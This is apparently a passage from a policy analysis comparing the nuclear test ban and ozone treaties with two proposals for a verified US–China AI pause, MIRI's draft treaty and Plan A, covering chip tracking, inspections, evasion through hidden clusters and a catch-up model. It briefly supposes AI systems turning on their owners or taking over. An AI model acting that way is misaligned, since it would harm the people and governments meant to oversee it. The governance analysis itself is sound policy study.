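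The treaty can take effect only after ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors when negotiators drew up the list. Nine have not ratified it: the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The last three have not signed it either. The rule was meant to keep any important nuclear state from staying outside, but it lets any one of the 44 stop the treaty from taking effect for everyone. Negotiators of an AI pause could avoid this by requiring ratification only from the few countries able to break the pause.

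American governments mostly kept paying for the network anyway. The George W. Bush administration opposed the treaty but continued to fund the monitoring stations, though it refused for several years to pay for inspection preparations. This arrangement made sense for the United States, which got worldwide data for a small sum and kept its freedom to test.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, but in November 2023 President Putin withdrew the ratification, saying that this put Russia in the same position as the United States. Russia remained a signatory, continued to host monitoring stations and promised not to test unless the United States did so first. The leading power's failure to ratify had given Russia a convenient precedent, although the war in Ukraine and Russia's wider conflict with the West probably mattered more to the timing.

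On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had told the Department of War to begin nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). The Department of Energy is responsible for nuclear tests, and some listeners thought he meant missile tests. A few days later, the energy secretary said the planned tests did not involve nuclear explosions. Trump also accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

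In early 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, describes the available seismic data as inconclusive in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The nuclear powers interpret the treaty as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but the network cannot reliably identify the smallest ones. Such tests are less useful than large ones, so the treaty can still be worthwhile even if some go undetected. But banning explosions too small to detect allows for accusations that nobody can settle from the network's data. Inspectors might have settled this one, but they have no right to visit Lop Nur until the treaty is in force.

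Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries had ratified the treaty by the autumn of 2026 and that Russian officials were blaming the United States for the delay. In November the Russian envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that nuclear testing might resume somewhere in the world and that Russia would then take "adequate measures" (Moscow 24, *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире*, 2026). The United States had still not carried out a nuclear explosion. In September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

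Officials from China, the weaker power, first raised the idea that China and the United States visit each other's nuclear laboratories, according to CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026), which cites CNN. Guancha's *美媒：中美正讨论互访核设施可能性* (2026) reports that the two sides have also discussed test sites, but that the talks are informal and at an early stage. Voluntary visits could reduce suspicion without waiting for nine ratifications, but either government could end them at any time.

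The leading power thus helped to supply a working detection system at little expense to itself, and weaker states trust the system enough to host and pay for it. Although the leading power did not supply a binding commitment, restraint has lasted, and only North Korea is known to have tested after 1998. But the largest powers refrain only as long as they choose to. They can accept this because a rival's first few tests would not overturn the nuclear balance. In an AI pause, a rival's resumption could be decisive, so a network that reliably detected the breach would be much less reassuring without an agreed response to it.

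## The ozone treaty and its fund

The Senate unanimously approved the Montreal Protocol of 1987, though it rejected the test ban treaty in 1999. The protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. The treaty is the clearest case of a global agreement in which the leading state's own gain exceeded the cost. Its members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

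### A halt that paid for itself

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and air conditioners and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would drift upward and release chlorine, which breaks down ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and cause more skin cancer. The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use at the time, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). American consumers soon cut their purchases of aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most sprays.

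In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to copy its ban on CFCs in sprays. Their doing so would have cost Americans little or nothing extra. European governments thought the science too speculative to justify such a ban, and Britain in particular listened to its large producer, Imperial Chemical Industries. The United States asked for much more after scientists reported in 1985 that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957.

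The Reagan administration was divided over a treaty. In early 1987 opponents, including Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, again questioned the evidence and warned of damage to the economy, according to the National Security Archive (2024). One participant recalled that a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers helped break the deadlock. The council found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost, even using industry's cost estimate.

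The EPA produced similar results, which Scott Barrett later published in *Environment and Statecraft* (2005). The monetary figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Cost | – | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefit | – | 1,352 | 3,554 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
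| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

These figures easily meet Olson's condition for acting alone. The United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent, even if no other country had acted. Sunstein concludes that it did not face a prisoner's dilemma, because it had no reason to cheat.

The benefits are very uncertain. The EPA counted cancers and cataracts through 2165 and gave future Americans' health a lot of weight. Sunstein's rough total for the whole world, based on a 1997 Canadian study that stopped at 2060, is about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. But the cost was so low that the conclusion holds even if the estimates are far off. The United States would have recovered its costs by receiving about 2 percent of Sunstein's worldwide total.

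The last row of the table shows that if the United States had stopped alone, the damage would have been delayed, but by 2100 growing use elsewhere would have destroyed almost as much ozone as if the United States had done nothing. The United States could therefore profit from stopping alone, but that would not save the ozone layer. The other $2.2 trillion of its expected benefit depended on other countries, so it had a strong reason to pay them to join.

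Sunstein contrasts the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gases. Prominent studies found that Kyoto would cost the United States much more than the country would gain, and the United States refused to ratify it. Europe, which had resisted the ozone controls, supported Kyoto. A leading power that took responsibility for the world in Kindleberger's sense might have backed both treaties, so the contrast favors Olson's narrower account of leadership. But it doesn't show whether the United States acted in the national interest or in the interest of industry, because American companies supported the ozone treaty and fought Kyoto.

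### Why the producers changed sides

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, at first called the link between chlorine and ozone loss "purely speculative". Its position began to change in 1986, apparently because research on safe substitutes was going well, and it supported an international freeze on emissions. It still refused to stop making CFCs, but in March 1988, three weeks after refusing again, it announced that it would end production as substitutes became available (NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*).

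DuPont's motives are not certain. It had a reputation to protect, and CFCs were not especially profitable. It also stood to profit from replacements. The 1978 ban had already taken away much of the American market for CFCs and given American companies a reason to look for alternatives. European officials suspected that American producers had secretly developed some.

*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) emphasizes that the companies making the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to make their replacements. The treaty therefore gave these companies a new market to replace the one it closed. DuPont wanted as many countries as possible to join, because its competitors could otherwise move production of cheap CFCs to countries outside the treaty. By 1990 Imperial Chemical Industries had also seen the commercial opportunity, and the European Community was asking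 for faster cuts.

### Making it worse to stay out

The United States went to Montreal in September 1987 asking for a 95 percent cut in CFCs, and the Europeans offered a freeze. They agreed to halve them by 1998. Developing countries still used few CFCs, but their use was growing. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had been responsible for more than 90 percent of CFCs. The two did not see why they should accept the same limits as the countries that had caused the problem.

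The protocol gave developing countries ten years before they had to cut their use of the controlled chemicals, and let them increase it up to a set level in the meantime. It also banned trade between members and nonmembers in these chemicals and in products that contained them. A country that stayed out could not sell refrigerators containing CFCs to members or buy CFCs from them. The negotiators also considered banning trade in goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but experts judged this impractical.

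In 1990 the members added the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance in poorer ones. These are the extra costs of switching to substitutes, such as that of converting a factory. The United Nations scale of assessments sets each richer country's contribution.

An example with invented numbers shows how the penalty and the payment work together. Suppose that switching costs a developing country 5 and that its own switch brings it 2 in better health. Losing trade with members would cost it 4, and the fund would pay the full 5.

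| | If it joins | If it stays out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trade ban and no fund | −3 | 0 | Stays out |
| Trade ban only | −3 | −4 | Joins, but is worse off than without a treaty |
| Fund only | 2 | 0 | Joins |
| Trade ban and fund | 2 | −4 | Joins |

The trade ban alone would make this country join, but the country would have good reason to resent the treaty. The fund alone would also make joining worthwhile, but the country might delay in the hope of a larger payment, because it would lose only 2 by waiting. With both the ban and the fund, it would lose 6. The ban therefore reduces the problem that Eichengreen identified in monetary systems, where the prospect of side payments encourages countries to threaten to leave.

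Members never had to use the ban against a country that refused to join. Barrett argues that the threat was credible because governments would have wanted to stop production from moving abroad. He also thinks developing countries could accept the penalties as legitimate because they had a say in the rules and the fund covered their costs.

### A small bill that Washington did not want to pay

On May 9, 1990, at a meeting in Geneva, the George H. W. Bush administration opposed the fund, though it had repeatedly endorsed the idea (The Christian Science Monitor's *CFC Fund Decision Showed Flaws in US Policymaking*). John Sununu, the White House chief of staff, had blocked it. Members of Congress, UN officials and British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher lobbied him and the president to reconsider (the same newspaper's editorial *US and the Ozone*).

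The administration gave in on June 15. It offered $25 million toward a $100 million fund, according to Time. One official told reporters that without such help, large producers such as China and India would probably not sign the strengthened treaty that members were about to negotiate (The Roanoke Times). The offer came with conditions. *Statement by Chief of Staff Sununu* (1990) proposed that the World Bank run the fund. The administration also insisted that the payments set no precedent for other kinds of aid, and it wanted the largest contributors to have the most say over the money.

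The $25 million was about a thousandth of what the EPA expected the treaty to cost the United States, and a far smaller fraction of the expected gain to the country. Meeting Olson's condition therefore did not guarantee that the leader would pay promptly. Sununu's concern about precedent suggests one reason. A government that agrees to pay poorer countries under one environmental treaty can expect them to ask for payment under the next, and climate negotiations were about to begin.

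At the London meeting in late June, Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the protocol (the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*). The same meeting agreed to eliminate the main CFCs by 2000. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries have half the seats on the fund's executive committee. A contested decision needs separate majorities of developing and developed countries, so the United States did not get a fund in which money decided the votes.

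Industrial countries committed $240 million to the fund for 1990 to 1993. By 1992 the United States had reversed its position and was asking for $400 million to $600 million for the next three years, while European governments wanted to pay less (Los Angeles Times, 1992). For 2018 to 2020, members agreed on $540 million, and NRDC's *Montreal Protocol Birthday Talks End on Upbeat Note* put the expected American share at about $37 million a year, or roughly a fifth.

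American support has since become less certain. In 2025 President Trump asked Congress to cancel money already approved for the protocol, as part of a $437 million cut to international programs (Society of Environmental Journalists (2025)). According to E&E News' *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, the United States was unlikely to leave the treaty, partly because leaving could hurt American businesses.

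In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029. Almost half is unspent money from earlier years. The other $360 million is new contributions, nearly a third less than the $526 million that the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/1* set for 2024 to 2026. The treaty's expert panel had estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion (allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026)). The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless describes the new sum as adequate.

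### How much of this would work for AI

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, treats incentives to join as one of the main elements of an agreement, alongside verification and auditing. The ozone treaty is a good model for these incentives, since the leader in an AI pause might also be able to afford a side payment. But the size of the payment would be harder to set. The Multilateral Fund could price its support fairly objectively because engineers can estimate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory, whereas nobody could calculate in the same way what a country loses by staying second in AI. China's new refrigerator factories also posed no danger to the United States, while chips or technology given to a rival might.

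Trade measures could work because few companies make the most advanced AI chips. However, the United States already restricts sales of these chips to China, so it has less to threaten and would have to offer access as a reward. A ban on goods made with the help of a forbidden model would also face the problem that defeated the ban on goods made using CFCs. An inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs but cannot tell from a finished drug or program which model helped design it.

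The protocol's schedule of technical reviews may be the easiest part to copy. Its Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, whose members include experts from the industries concerned, reports regularly on which substitutes work and what they cost. Governments then adjust the limits, and in this way they turned a 50 percent cut into a complete phaseout. The panel was still advising on halon in aircraft and the fund's next budget in July 2026 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026)). Parties to an AI pause could similarly lower a limit on computing power as training methods improved. But AI companies would profit if a panel found that the pause was no longer necessary, whereas chemical companies could profit when the ozone panel found a substitute.

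The ozone treaty differs most from an AI pause in what the leader gives up. Most of the EPA's $21 billion belongs under L, the leader's loss from stopping in the earlier inequality, and it was small compared with the benefit. Halting AI development might put the United States behind a rival, whereas giving up CFCs and halons did not, even though the armed forces also used them.

A more capable model also has no obvious substitute. Companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, which would limit their losses. A company that had found a safer way to build powerful systems might even support a ban on the riskier way, much as DuPont came to support limits on CFCs. But a pause on all more capable models would keep companies from selling their next product and would not create a market for a replacement.

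Cheating on the ozone treaty also does its damage slowly. Measurements of the atmosphere show more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now controls, than countries' reports account for. In November 2026 the members encouraged one another to share data voluntarily and asked for more research, but they could not agree on how to set up new monitoring stations. They can take years to resolve such a discrepancy because, unlike a breakout from an AI pause, it gives no country a decisive advantage in the meantime.

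## Two proposals for a verified US–China pause

In an AI pause, governments might have only weeks to find a violation and respond to it, whereas they can study an unexplained gas in the atmosphere for years. Two groups of researchers have worked out in detail how the United States and China could detect and respond to violations within weeks. In both designs, the two countries run the system together and inspect each other's data centers.

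*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI. They want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. They think this could take decades.

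In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published another design, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a year-by-year story, which they call a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the two governments make a deal in 2029. AI then advances at a controlled pace until about 2035, when the governments hold it at the level of the best human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

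| | MIRI draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Large training runs, and research toward more capable AI | Development of AI above an agreed ceiling, which rises until about 2035 |
| How long | Until superintelligence is safe to build, perhaps decades | From about 2035 to 2040, or longer if safety research needs it |
| Number of chips | The two governments may cap production | Keeps growing |
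| AI research | Partly banned | Open to the public |
| Who decides | A council of the United States and China | Each country regulates its own companies, and governments bargain over disputes |

### Finding the chips

MIRI's draft limits AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval, and smaller ones do not. The ban would cover runs of a size that companies were already doing, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models but could train them further with at most 10²³ operations.

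The draft measures computing power in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 working at a realistic pace performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. People could keep that many chips without monitoring, but any larger cluster would have to be at a declared site. The draft also gives a timetable for finding the clusters.

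| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time it needs to reach 10²⁴ operations | When authorities should have found all clusters this large |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The largest data centers use as much electricity as a small city, and satellites can detect their power lines and waste heat. To find smaller clusters, governments would check sales records, interview technicians and encourage whistleblowers. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 chips to declared sites. That deadline looks unrealistic, since its authors' timetable allows two years just to find the smallest clusters. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

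The two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan. Both designs also put inspectors in chip factories to follow each new chip to a declared site. This is practical because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print them.

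Small clusters are the weak point. Finding them depends mainly on the host country's police and business records. This should work well against a company that hides chips from its government, but much less well when the government itself is hiding them from its rival.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Under MIRI's draft, companies would still own their chips, and large data centers could stay where they are. Any training run above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, who would first check that its code used only permitted methods. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Plan A would also have each country's auditors visit the other's data centers and check the monitoring equipment.

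*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) groups these methods by what a country needs from its rival: nothing, access for inspectors, or an agreement about hardware. Access is the quickest to arrange once both sides are willing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that most of the methods it reviewed needed years of research, but that inspectors could often make up for missing technology. The table uses Scher and Thiergart's estimates, except for the estimate of two to five years, which the MIRI draft takes from work by Onni Aarne and colleagues.

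| Method | Purpose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Count chips and make sure none leave | Usable now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Reveal hidden sites and research | Usable now |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Let models answer questions but prevent large training runs | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor added to each chip | Record or restrict what the chip does | Under two years to design and test, then time to install |
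| Controls inside the chip that can resist secret tampering by a government | Allow monitoring from a distance | Two to five years, then time to make or refit chips |
| Repeating a sample of the declared work | Test whether the operator's records are true | Needs a data center that both sides trust |

Slow connections between chips are promising because inspectors would need to see only the cables, not the code. Chips that train a model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while a model that answers a question sends out only text. If each group of 128 chips had a slow link to the rest, the groups could still answer questions but could not train a model together efficiently.

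Plan A estimates that its monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. This fits Scher and Thiergart's estimate for the added processor but is more optimistic than their view of the field as a whole. A pause that began before the equipment was ready would depend on in-person inspections of data centers, which expose the most secrets. Coe and Vaynman found that countries often reject arms control for this reason. MIRI's draft would let military and other sensitive sites rely more on automated monitoring and less on foreign visitors, but most of the automated methods do not exist yet.

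*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only totals, such as the operations used to train a model, will probably not be enough. MIRI's authors were willing to let existing models run partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. By July 2026, Kokotajlo was warning in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that AI companies were automating their own jobs before anyone else's. Inspectors might now have to find out what a permitted model is working on, which MIRI's authors consider much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

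As the leading power, the United States could pay for the research and develop much of this technology itself. The think tank IFP proposes that a government body and American companies jointly build prototypes and a fully verifiable data center, and that the defense research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation set up research programs. Chinese engineers would still have to take the devices apart before their government could rely on them. Joint testing would make the results more credible than American research alone.

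### Better training methods and secret projects

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. MIRI estimates that the number needed falls by an average factor of three each year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²², and the 16 unmonitored chips could train it in a month instead of two years. A single invention can also bring several years' worth of savings at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations about sevenfold.

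The draft therefore bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow many of them. They concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers, working on a different approach to AI, might escape notice.

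Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. Companies would publish their research so that outsiders could spot dangerous methods, and governments would then ban their use. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that open publication could spread a discovery that made superintelligence possible on modest hardware. An author replied that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to stricter rules if they gained political support. Another participant argued that secrecy would not protect the deal either, because if only the two governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

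MIRI's ban protects better against this danger because it makes the discovery less likely. But it is harder to enforce, because a government can count chips more easily than it can track ideas.

The two designs also differ in how much harm a secret project could do. Plan A assumes that China hides as many chips as it can, about 1.5 percent of its total, and calculates that these would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Kokotajlo adds that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with legal projects. MIRI can't make this argument, because its treaty halts legal AI development, so a secret project would only have to pass a fixed point. MIRI relies instead on spies and on whistleblowers, who would have a right to asylum abroad. It expects intelligence agencies to notice any large project, since it would involve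 many people and chips.

### Judging a violation and responding

Under MIRI's draft, a country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Executive Council can order an inspection, and the country must open the site within 24 hours. But the council must be unanimous, and its only initial members are the United States and China. Either can therefore block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it broke the rules, which is a serious flaw in a treaty between rivals. Under the test ban, no single country can block an inspection.

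The draft partly makes up for this by having each government reach its own verdict. A technical body would pass everything it learned to both governments, which would add what their own satellites and spies had found. This satisfies Keohane's condition that the less informed side should not depend on the better informed one, but it leaves no neutral judge if the governments disagree.

The five days are probably short enough. A cluster of 100,000 chips could exceed the 10²⁴ limit before the accused government had to acknowledge the complaint, but this would hardly be decisive, since companies had already trained at least 50 models above that limit by mid-2025. A run a thousand times larger would take the same chips about four months.

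The other side could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military strikes on data centers. Any member with credible evidence could act alone, and the others would promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. The authors cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but China and the United States do, and it is hard to imagine either accepting a strike on its territory because a treaty allowed it.

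Plan A tries to make the response easier by putting each country's data centers where the other could destroy them. Nearly all American data centers would be in Mongolia, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them encrypted permission. Plan A calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives reasons to doubt the threat. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Plan A estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. One that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so a government that hesitated for a few days would be too late.

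If China caught the United States cheating in 2040, it would have good reason to hesitate before attacking American data centers. In this scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's computing power and the United States has 35 percent. If each destroyed the other's data centers, they would be left with their chips in storage, which are split according to their shares before the deal: 8 percent for China and 80 percent for the United States. China would fall from more than half of American computing power to a tenth of it, and both economies would be in ruins. The leading power's threat is therefore more credible than the trailing power's, although the trailing power needs one more.

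Plan A includes the threat of destruction because more computing power makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous. A failed deal is meant to return both sides to roughly where they started. Forethought would prefer to stop building chips and data centers first, and allow more later if that proved safe. Lifting a limit on new data centers would be much easier than persuading governments to demolish existing ones.

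Someone also has to decide when to carry out the threat. Algorism points out that an unexplained use of computing could be an accounting error or the first sign of a secret project. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no formal procedure for settling such questions. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that American regulators consider dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The president and Xi Jinping shout at and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a ban that applies to both countries.

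One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even case-by-case bargaining would be a big improvement on the present if both sides could see each other's research. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas experts would disagree about whether an AI project was dangerous. The critic has the stronger case, since a country is unlikely to put its economy within its rival's reach without knowing what counts as a violation. MIRI's numerical limits define a violation more clearly, though its council might never agree that someone had exceeded them.

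### What the leading power pays and gives up

Verification would be cheap compared with the data centers it monitors. Plan A estimates that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data center, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion data center. MIRI's draft gives no total. The members of the Executive Council would pay the regular budget, so at first the United States and China would share all of it. Governments might also have to compensate chip owners. The US Constitution, for example, requires payment when the government takes private property.

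C in the earlier inequality is therefore small, and the decision depends almost entirely on L, the leader's loss from stopping. MIRI acknowledges that its agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI", gives up the benefits of better models and could hurt financial markets. Under Plan A, the leader loses even more of its advantage. The United States has ten times as much computing power as China before the deal, but less than twice as much by 2040. China also gets access to every published American method. Forethought worries that if the deal collapsed and a race began, China could win it, and China's leader might then rule the world. It still thinks the plan reduces the risk of AI taking over by more than it increases the risk of this outcome.

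Both groups reply that the lead is worth less than it seems. Researchers at MIRI thought in 2025 that a Chinese company could catch up within about six months if the United States paused alone, and that superintelligence would probably destroy whoever built it. Kokotajlo says that AI could turn on the country that owns it, or help a president or company seize power there, whereas nuclear weapons pose little danger of this kind to their owners. If they are right, L may be negative, as it perhaps was for the United States in 1921. But a government that expects to control its AI would consider L very large, and neither plan offers the leader anything else to make up for it.

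That disagreement matters more than any detail of the inspections. MIRI wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. Plan A puts the chance of anything like its proposal happening at 5 to 20 percent.

MIRI's proposal would let the leader make concessions in stages, starting with a joint declaration and some sharing of information. The two governments would then report to each other every year on their most powerful systems and the locations of their data centers, and give notice of large training runs. They would accept limits only after trying out inspections. This avoids the worst feature of the Baruch Plan, because neither side has to reveal everything while the other keeps its advantage.

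Kokotajlo now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies build largely on American progress. A leader that moved first in this way would lose less than it appears to, but only while its rival still depended on its discoveries.

### What China and other countries would get

China would gain the right to inspect American data centers, which is more than the International Atomic Energy Agency can demand of American weapons sites. MIRI's draft also gives China an equal vote. Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, so the treaty would lift much of the current American restriction on sales to China. But the council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking machines unanimously, so the United States could go on refusing to sell them. MIRI fears that a country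 might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

Plan A would bring China much closer to equality with the United States. The plan predicts that China would accept because China is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. The critic who faulted the plan's missing procedures also doubts this, noting that China is only about eight months behind in AI and is ahead in batteries, robots and many other industries. A confident rising power might see no need for such an intrusive agreement. One of the plan's authors agreed that this would weaken China's motive but said it would strengthen America's, since the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal. The best time for a deal may therefore be when each side thinks the other might win.

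Other countries would get chips and AI services for joining MIRI's treaty, and could face sanctions if they refused. A country would have to give a year's notice to leave, and surrender or disable its large clusters and its most important chip-making equipment. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants. Other members could recommend amendments, but the United States and China could change the treaty without their consent. France and Britain might not accept such a junior role. The authors expect powerful countries to join only if it suits their interests, and leave room for more seats on the council.

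Plan A offers other countries access to AI, a share of the wealth it creates and data centers on their territory. By 2040 they have 45 percent of the world's computing power, up from 12 percent before the deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. The other countries' new strength could also upset the balance between the United States and China. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centers within China's reach, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them if Europe cheated.

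### Who would restrain the two governments?

A system that monitors every large data center could also help a government control its people. MIRI's proposal acknowledges that governments could misuse centralized chips and the tracking of researchers, but argues that the present course is more dangerous because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. It would limit the inspectors' powers and make their work more transparent. These safeguards would be more convincing if countries other than the United States and China had a vote.

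The essay that criticizes Plan A's procedures also objects to its effect on privacy. The plan predicts that most of the economy will run on AI, and it would give government monitors physical access to nearly all of that activity. For up to 100,000 H100s' worth of computing, it guarantees that companies will not store users' conversations. It offers a weaker guarantee for up to 100 million and none for up to 100 billion. If all three categories reached their limits, the full guarantee would cover about a millionth of the total.

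One of the authors replied that the plan would still work with much more private use and without its ban on releasing advanced models for anyone to run. The author also argued that the plan would spread power by bringing more companies and countries to the frontier and letting the public see how companies train their models. A commenter was not persuaded, because governments strong enough to carry out the plan could drop the parts that protect everyone else. Mutual inspection would do little to prevent this, since each government has a strong reason to check whether its rival is training a forbidden model, but much less reason to check whether its rival is spying on its own citizens.

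## A model of a pause between a leader and a follower

Both designs for a US–China pause depend on each side having time to respond when the other cheats. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long that time might be, how it shrinks during a pause, and when two rivals would still choose to comply. His leader and follower correspond to the leading and trailing powers. He took some of his illustrative inputs from forecasters' judgments and chose the others himself, so his dates show how the parts of the problem interact and do not predict how long a real treaty would last.

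### Why a halted leader stays ahead

The leader's raw lead is the time since it was at the follower's present level. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, and they would have less left to borrow as the gap closed.

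Gan assumes a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. The assumed lead is close to the historical average. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The catch-up time is only a judgment, since no leader has ever halted.

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research moves it forward by a fixed amount, a, each month. Borrowing closes a fixed share, δ, of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G when the leader halts, the follower catches up after T months:

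T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

Here u is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, the raw lead it has to close is G / (a + δG) months. Dividing T by this raw lead gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, which equals 1 when the follower borrows nothing and grows with the amount it borrows. For catch-up to take twice as long as the raw lead, u must be about 3.9, which means borrowing supplies about 80 percent of the follower's progress at that moment.

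The table applies the formula to an initial gap of 100 units, an arbitrary scale.

| Months after the halt | Gap remaining | Borrowed progress per month | Own research per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 59 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 31 | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 9 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. In the full model, where the follower's own research also speeds up as its models improve and its computing power grows, borrowing supplies 81 percent of its initial progress. Nobody has measured this share directly. It follows from the assumed six and twelve months, and a raw lead of eight months would reduce it to about 58 percent in the simple version of the model.

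A leader that slows down without stopping can stay ahead indefinitely if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the example, this takes less than 1 percent of the leader's computing power, compared with the 50 percent it uses to improve its models at full speed. But the gap still shrinks, so the leader would have little time to react if the follower sped up.

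### What the follower's consent adds

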